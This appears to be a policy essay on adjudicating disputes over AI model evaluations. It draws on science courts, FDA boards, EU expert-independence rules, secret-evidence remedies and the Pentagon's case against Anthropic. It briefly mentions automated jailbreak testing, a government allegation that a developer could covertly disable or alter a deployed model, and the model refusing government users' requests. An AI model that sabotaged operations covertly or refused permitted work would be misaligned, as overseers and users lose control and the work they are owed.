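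In 1996 a judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review whether the implants caused disease. They took about two years and found no convincing link. The women suing then objected that one of the four had financial ties to a manufacturer while serving on the panel, but the judge kept the report. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid in AI evaluation, which has far fewer experts to choose from than medicine does.

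The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a more ambitious proposal in *Science* in 1967, for an institution that would settle the scientific part of a public controversy and leave the political and moral parts to elected officials. A government task force he led worked out the details of this "science court" in 1976. Each side would list its factual claims for the other to accept or dispute. Advocates with scientific training would argue the disputed claims before a panel of scientists and question each other. The panel would publish its conclusions about the facts without recommending a policy.

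In the debugger example, both sides would presumably accept "the model succeeded in 18 of 60 trials with a debugger". They would dispute the claim "most attackers would use a debugger", and the panel would decide it. Neither side could submit "a 20% success rate is too dangerous", since that is a value judgement.

Kantrowitz wanted judges from fields next to the one in dispute, who would understand the arguments but have no position to defend. This idea suits AI well. Few people design evaluations of advanced models, but many statisticians can tell whether 60 trials are enough to support a conclusion. Many security engineers know what tools attackers use, and psychologists who design exams have studied for decades what a test score can prove. With some help from evaluators and a few days of preparation, they could probably judge most disputes over measurement.

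No federal agency adopted the science court. It came closest to being tried in Minnesota, where farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line across their land. In 1977 Governor Rudy Perpich offered them a science court on the line's health effects. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether the state needed the line and why it had to cross their land, and the two sides never agreed on terms. Anthropic might similarly have refused a hearing limited to what Amazon's jailbreak unlocked if it also wanted to argue that withdrawing the model hurt defenders.

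### The aspartame board

The FDA came closer to Kantrowitz's idea with its public board of inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists that holds a hearing run more like a scientific meeting than a trial. The parties nominate candidates, and the commissioner selects the members. The agency first used a board for aspartame. It had approved the sweetener in 1974 but put the approval on hold after a consumer lawyer and a psychiatrist who studied brain damage objected. The FDA then spent years checking the manufacturer's earlier studies.

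The board sat for three days in early 1980. It found that aspartame was unlikely to cause brain damage in the way the psychiatrist feared. But it thought that studies in rats had not ruled out brain tumours, and it recommended withholding approval pending more research. In July 1981 the commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, rejected this recommendation. He argued that the board had underestimated how often untreated rats develop such tumours, and so had overestimated the risk from aspartame. He also cited a newer Japanese study.

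This was a dispute about a baseline, much like the question of what other AI models can already do. The board's members were experts on the brain and on nutrition, and none specialised in statistics. Even three eminent, independent scientists can evidently lack the skill a case requires. Large reviews by food regulators have since found aspartame safe at permitted intakes, which tends to support Hayes on the tumours. The commissioner's power to overrule the board may have prevented a mistake, but it also made the board look like a formality to people who distrusted the FDA. The agency has seldom used such a board since.

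### The EU's rules for independent experts

Article 3 of the regulation lists what the European Commission must consider when assessing whether the outside experts it appoints to evaluate a model are independent of AI providers. The factors include shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. This requirement protects providers from evaluators who depend on repeat business from the Commission, but in a small field it could count against the people with the most experience.

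Under Article 4, the Commission finds experts through open calls and can keep a standing list to appoint from without running a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use an EU procurement procedure. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment on the basis of that objection only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation does not pause the evaluation while the objection is considered.

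Uuk thought the draft's criteria were weaker than those of comparable EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks about interests going back five years. Both publish experts' declarations of interests. Uuk also noted that the draft did not cover research funding, access to computing or seats on advisory boards. The final text met some of the requests.

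| Uuk's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests | Required |
| The public can see the declarations | Not expressly required |
| Experts lose their appointment if they lose their independence | The Commission may end the appointment, but does not have to |
| No current ties of any kind to providers, including through close family | Experts must stay independent, but the listed factors omit research funding, advisory posts and family |
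| No restrictions on past ties until August 2028, then automatic exclusion for any conflict in the previous 12 months | Neither |
| A 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards | None |

The most serious gap is the lack of a ban on evaluators later working for providers, since an evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient. The regulation requires a provider's own outside experts to report such moves for three years, but it places no matching duty on the Commission's evaluators.

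### Stricter conflict rules and a smaller pool

Uuk accepted that strict rules could leave too few qualified evaluators and saw experience at an AI company as an asset. The proposed transition until 2028 was meant to let industry experts become evaluators while the profession grew.

U.S. federal law already keeps some of these people out. It generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and many AI experts hold stock options or similar stakes in their employers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that few people want to give up such a stake for a short appointment, and that restrictions on later jobs can outlast the appointment. The "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants would run into both problems.

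Suppose three experts decide each case by majority vote and make mistakes independently. The table compares an ideal panel with two less desirable ones.

| Panel | Correct when the developer is right | Correct when the developer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent experts, each right 80% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Two of those experts and one who always sides with the developer | 96% | 64% |
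| Three independent but less experienced people, each right 65% of the time | 72% | 72% |

If developers are right in half of all cases, the panel with the biased member is correct 80% of the time, against 72% for the less experienced panel. But when the developer is wrong, it wins 36% of the time before the panel with the biased member and 28% before the less experienced one. A regulator that mainly fears approving a dangerous model should prefer the strict rule, while one that cares equally about both kinds of mistake might accept the conflict of interest. Few experts are this biased, but those who trained at the same few companies may make the same mistakes, which would make every panel in the table less reliable than it looks.

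How strict the independence rules should be probably depends on the role. A witness with ties to a developer can still be useful, because the other side can point out the ties. A judge's ties are harder to correct for, so judges should face the strictest rules. Judges are also the easiest to recruit from neighbouring fields. The FDA can let an advisory committee member with a financial conflict take part if it publishes a waiver with its reasons.

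Experts can also depend too heavily on the government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the US testing centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared findings could be altered or toned down to suit the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports on models. If the White House wanted to restrict a model, as it did with Fable 5, a developer would have good reason to ask for a judge independent of both the White House and competitors.

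### AI assistance for judges

AI tools could relieve part of the shortage of independent experts. Britain's testers already use an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts to find a way past its safeguards, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express. An AI assistant could compare the prompts in all 60 trials, find the line that a tester added after trial 30, and recalculate the success rate without the affected trials. A judge could check each result against the logs. The assistant could also suggest questions for the experts, which would help a small citizens' group as much as a judge.

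It is riskier to ask an assistant who is right. In the debate experiments, some AI judges became much less accurate after hearing both sides. The strongest models also come from the companies most likely to be parties to a dispute or competitors of a party. Anthropic could reasonably object if a judge used an OpenAI model to assess a test of Claude, and the regulator could object if the judge used Claude. An open model that the regulator runs on its own computers would keep the case files away from both companies, though some other developer would still have built it.

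The rule that a decision must rest on the record raises another problem, because an assistant brings in knowledge from its training that neither party has seen. It is in the same position as the EPA's six scientists, except that nobody can call it as a witness in the usual way. The parties might then start a second dispute, over the assistant's advice, in which they demand the judge's prompts and the assistant's answers, rerun the prompts with different wording, and argue about whether the judge had gotten the best advice it could give.

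Courts have already had trouble with less ambitious uses of AI. In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft rulings that contained serious errors. Newer models make fewer such errors, but a losing party will still look for them. A judge could limit arguments over errors by using an AI assistant only for work that the parties can repeat, and by giving them its output before the decision, with a few days to respond.

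## Secret evidence, short-lived models and the cost of delay

Nobody can repeat a disputed test unless the testers kept a detailed record of what they did. Some of those details may be secret, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time a judge has seen them.

### What the record of an evaluation must hold

The record must identify the exact model. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the safest identifier is a digital fingerprint of its weights file. The record must also list the safeguards the testers left on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a test of Mythos 5 reveals little about how well Fable 5's classifiers work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind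 each conclusion and treat it as expired when any of them no longer holds.

To rerun the test, the other side needs the prompts, the tools, the time limits and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. It also needs the transcripts, which are full logs of what the model wrote and which commands it ran. A transcript can show that the model found the flag in a log file and never exploited the flaw. The record should also include the scoring rules and, if an AI model did the scoring, that model's version and instructions.

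Testers can easily leave discarded runs out of their reports. Suppose the regulator's testers in the worked example started 75 trials, of which 15 crashed, and reported 18 successes in the other 60 (30%). If the test computers failed, the testers were right to leave out the crashed runs. But if the model's own clumsy commands caused the crashes, those runs count as failures. The success rate then falls to 24%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 35%, which is much weaker evidence that the rate is above 20%. The logs of the 15 runs would probably show what caused the crashes.

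The developer should also have to keep a copy of the model until the dispute ends. Otherwise nobody can run new trials.

### Why the parties cannot always see it

Both sides have trade secrets. A developer does not want competitors to learn how its classifiers work, and a regulator wants to keep its test tasks out of the next model's training data. The evidence may also include a competitor's confidential results.

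Some evidence would help attackers if published. The main exhibit in a dispute over safeguards is often a jailbreak, and the transcript of a successful cyberattack test may amount to working instructions for an attack. This reason for secrecy is often temporary, because the material is much less dangerous once the developer has blocked the jailbreak or the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

Governments also rely on classified sources. Officials may have intelligence about who is using a model, or their test tasks may reveal what they know about foreign networks. The executive order of June 2026 classified the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, so a developer could face a restriction based on a score that officials refuse to explain.

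Courts and regulators have several ways to use secret evidence without publishing it.

| Remedy | How it works | What it costs in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order | A judge limits who may read a document and forbids them to use it for anything else | Outside lawyers and experts can read it, but the developer's engineers usually cannot |
| Cleared counsel | A lawyer with a security clearance reads classified evidence on the developer's behalf | The lawyer cannot ask the client about it |
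| Closed session | The judge hears sensitive testimony without the public, and sometimes without one of the parties | Outsiders cannot spot mistakes, and an excluded party cannot answer |
| Neutral rerun | An independent tester repeats the test in a secure laboratory and reports the result | The parties have to trust choices they cannot fully check |

Protective orders are routine in American patent cases, and the EU's rule that only outside advisers may read the full file works similarly. Lawyers with security clearances are harder to get quickly. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret clearance. Vetting one lawyer should take less time, but a developer without cleared lawyers could still wait months.

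A cleared lawyer who cannot consult the client may also miss the obvious answer to an accusation. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that when the government uses secret evidence to place restrictions on a terrorism suspect, it must tell him enough about the case to instruct his cleared advocate effectively. By that standard, officials should at least tell a developer which of its models they tested, for what ability, and with what kind of tools.

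A neutral rerun is the most useful remedy in disputes over measurement. In the debugger example, 60 trials of up to four hours each would take at most 240 hours of running time, and a neutral tester could finish in a day or two by running many at once. Each side would give its tools and settings to the neutral tester, so neither would have to see the other's secrets. But the rerun would not reveal that the regulator's tester had tried five prompts and kept the best one.

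Regulators could also disclose more than they might expect, including the number of attempts, the tools, the time limits and the number of discarded runs. These details would rarely help an attacker, and a developer could find many errors with them alone.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The closest American court case about security evidence on an AI model is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The case concerns the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax limits in its contract on how the military could use the model, and it did not depend on a test score. President Trump and Secretary Hegseth announced the ban on social media on 27 February. The formal decisions, dated 3 March, designated Anthropic a supply-chain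 risk under two statutes. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged one designation in the D.C. Circuit and the other in the federal district court in northern California.

The record the government filed in California was thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon and its contractors test every Claude model before they use it, with prompts that imitate real tasks. The government did not discuss that testing in the record or explain why it would fail to catch a hidden fault.

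Anthropic had no chance to answer beforehand. A letter on 4 March announced that the designation was already in effect and gave the company 30 days to appeal. According to a brief by Anthropic (2026), the formal determination arrived only on 19 March, ten days after the company sued. Once it knew the government's reasons, Anthropic explained that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it. The government offered no contrary evidence. Michael had repeated his claim in a sworn declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, did not include it.

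Secrecy does not explain the lack of notice, because the government filed the entire record on the court's public docket. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the agency's own record, and because of its late start, Anthropic had been unable to put anything about its technology into that record. Judge Rita Lin therefore had to decide whether she could consider the company's technical explanation, and she accepted it as background.

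### Two rulings on the right to reply

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that unless the government can show real urgency, it must notify a company before labelling it a security risk, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the company respond at least in writing. She took this rule largely from earlier D.C. Circuit decisions, including one in August 2026 about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, and others about groups the State Department had listed as terrorist organisations. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting to punish the company for its public criticism.

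On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute at issue in California covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation whatever the company's motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). The government had by then dropped its claim about models already in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

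The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. The refusals that the government stressed in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not the version built for national security work. Anthropic later resolved the problem. A record listing the model version beside each refusal would have shown this difference.

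The majority held that the Pentagon satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and letting it contest the decision afterwards (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). It accepted that the government needed to act quickly. According to the petition for rehearing quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority also considered the procedural shortcuts harmless because an earlier reply from Anthropic "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision.

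Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the statute at sabotage and deception, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being called a security threat. At the May hearing, she had described the designation as "a spectacular overreach" and doubted that the Pentagon had supported it with evidence, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

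If Hegseth acted on Michael's belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, an earlier letter from the company's engineers could have removed the Pentagon's main reason for acting. No technical explanation would have helped if he acted because Anthropic had rejected a contract term. A restriction based on an evaluation is more like the remote shutdown case, because a logging error or a leaked answer can change the score, so Lin's reasoning fits it better.

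The claim of urgency is also open to doubt. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". The government could reply that it needed to stop new uses at once, even if ending existing ones took time.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force, and a permanent injunction blocks the one in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds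 Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). For now, a developer cannot count on seeing the evidence before a restriction takes effect if officials cite an urgent security risk.

### Rulings on models that developers have replaced

The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to decide Anthropic's case, on an expedited schedule. AI companies release new models faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.5 by June, and GPT-5.6 and its first Astra models by September. The table assumes that a developer replaces its leading model every three months.

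| Procedure | Length | New models in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing on a suspension under the FRONTIER Act | 1 month | 0 |
| EPA hearing on the insecticide flubendiamide | 5 months | 1 |
| Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit | 6½ months | 2 |
| Written withdrawal of the drug Pepaxto | 7½ months | 2 |
| Contested reactor licence under the NRC's new rule | 11 to 13½ months | 3 or 4 |
| Patent trial | 18 months | 6 |
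| Public hearing on the drug Makena | 30 months | 10 |

A ruling on a retired model can still matter. If a judge decides that testers may give a model a debugger, that ruling applies to its successors too. A finding that a model can carry out a certain attack is some evidence that the next model can as well, since it will usually be at least as capable. Fines concern past conduct, so replacing the model does not end the case. If the developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep using it for years.

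Findings about safeguards go out of date fastest. Within three weeks of the order, Anthropic's new classifier had changed whether Amazon's technique worked on Fable 5. A judge could therefore state which model version and safeguards a finding covers, and let the developer reopen it with a new test when either changes.

US federal courts generally do not decide disputes that no longer matter to the parties, but they can hear a case about a short-lived order if the government is likely to do the same thing to the same party again. In Kingdomware Technologies v. United States (2016), the Supreme Court applied this exception to government contracts that had lasted less than two years, because two years was too short for the courts to finish reviewing them. Few orders against an AI model would last longer than that. The government also cannot always end a case by withdrawing an order. In FBI v.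 Fikre (2024), the Court let a man continue his lawsuit after the government had taken him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off. A developer could cite that ruling if Commerce lifted an export order but kept the right to reimpose it, as it did with Fable 5.

### Restricting a model while the dispute continues

The APA normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before suspending the licence. The Act makes an exception when public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

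Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's regulation on AI Act proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures against a provider before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that would establish one if nobody rebutted it. In the worked example, the Commission could presumably rely on its 18 successes in 60 trials if the provider had promised extra protections above 20% and added none. An order against a dangerous model whose provider had followed all the rules would be harder to justify.

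The article sets no expiry date for interim measures and no deadline for opening the case afterwards. The provider cannot see the file at that stage, so it might have to contest a ban without the test logs, although it could ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order. EU competition law offers more protection because its interim measures last for a fixed period, which the Commission can renew. An expiry date, like the 45-day limit on provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act, gives officials a reason to decide quickly.

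A simple test can help a regulator choose whether to restrict a model in the meantime. Let $p$ be the chance that the adverse finding is right, $h$ the monthly harm if it is right and the model stays available, and $c$ the monthly cost of withholding the model if the finding is wrong. That cost includes the developer's lost sales and the losses of users, such as security teams that relied on the model. The regulator should restrict the model if

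$$p \times h > (1-p) \times c$$

The left side is the expected harm from leaving the model available for a month, and the right side is the expected loss from withholding it for a month. The inequality is equivalent to $p > c/(h+c)$.

In the worked example, each side has good evidence for the success rate with its own tools, so $p$ is roughly the chance that the regulator's tools are the right ones. Suppose $p$ is 50%, $h$ is $40 million and $c$ is $20 million. Leaving the model available then costs $20 million a month on average and withholding it costs $10 million, so the regulator should restrict it. With these values of $h$ and $c$, it should restrict the model whenever $p$ is above one third.

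The answer depends heavily on $h$, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. A monthly harm of $40 million could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of an attack that does $40 billion of damage. An official who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 would put $h$ at $4 million. Leaving the model available would then cost only $2 million a month on average, so the regulator should allow it.

The D.C. Circuit made a similar comparison in April, when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In terms of the test, they treated $c$ as small and $h$ as large. If $h$ is 100 times $c$, the test favours a restriction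 whenever $p$ is above about 1%, so even weak evidence is enough. A judge should therefore ask officials to support their estimate of the harm as well as the test score.

Lin's court had reached the opposite result two weeks earlier, when it blocked the other designation for the duration of the lawsuit. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by ordinary means, so the order put a relatively small burden on the government.

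Officials also have a reason to overestimate $h$, because they do not bear the losses from a mistaken restriction. A company that obtains a preliminary injunction from a US federal court normally has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrong. The rules exempt the federal government from this requirement.

### When a slower procedure pays

A slower procedure costs more while the dispute lasts but may save money afterwards by reducing mistakes. Suppose a written procedure takes one month and is wrong 20% of the time, while a hearing takes six months and is wrong 10% of the time. These error rates are guesses, since nobody has measured them for AI disputes. Suppose also that a wrong final decision costs $40 million a month if it releases a dangerous model and $20 million a month if it bans a safe one. If the two mistakes are equally likely, the average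 cost is $30 million a month.

The regulator restricts the model during the dispute, at an expected cost of $10 million a month. After the ruling, the expected cost of mistakes is $6 million a month for the written procedure and $3 million for the hearing. The table shows the total expected cost by how long the ruling would matter, counted from the start of the dispute.

| How long the ruling matters | One-month written procedure | Six-month hearing |
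|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $40 million | $60 million |
| 12 months | $76 million | $78 million |
| 24 months | $148 million | $114 million |

The hearing pays for itself after about 13 months. If it only reduced the error rate to 15%, it would need about 19 months.

A ruling can matter for more or less time than the disputed model is in use. A ruling that testers may use a debugger could govern every licence for two years, even if the developer retired the model after six months, while a ruling on whether one filter stopped one jailbreak may matter for only a few weeks.

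The choice of interim measure can change which procedure costs less. If the regulator left the model on sale during the dispute, each month of waiting would cost $20 million instead of $10 million. Over 24 months, the written procedure would then cost $158 million and the hearing $174 million, so the hearing's extra accuracy would no longer be worth the wait.

A narrower restriction has the opposite effect. Suppose that a stricter filter prevented 90% of the harm but cost users $4 million a month by blocking harmless requests. Waiting would then cost $6 million a month, including the remaining $2 million of expected harm. Over 12 months, the hearing would cost $54 million and the written procedure $72 million. A regulator that can find a filter like this can justify a slower and more careful procedure, even for a model with only a year left on the market.
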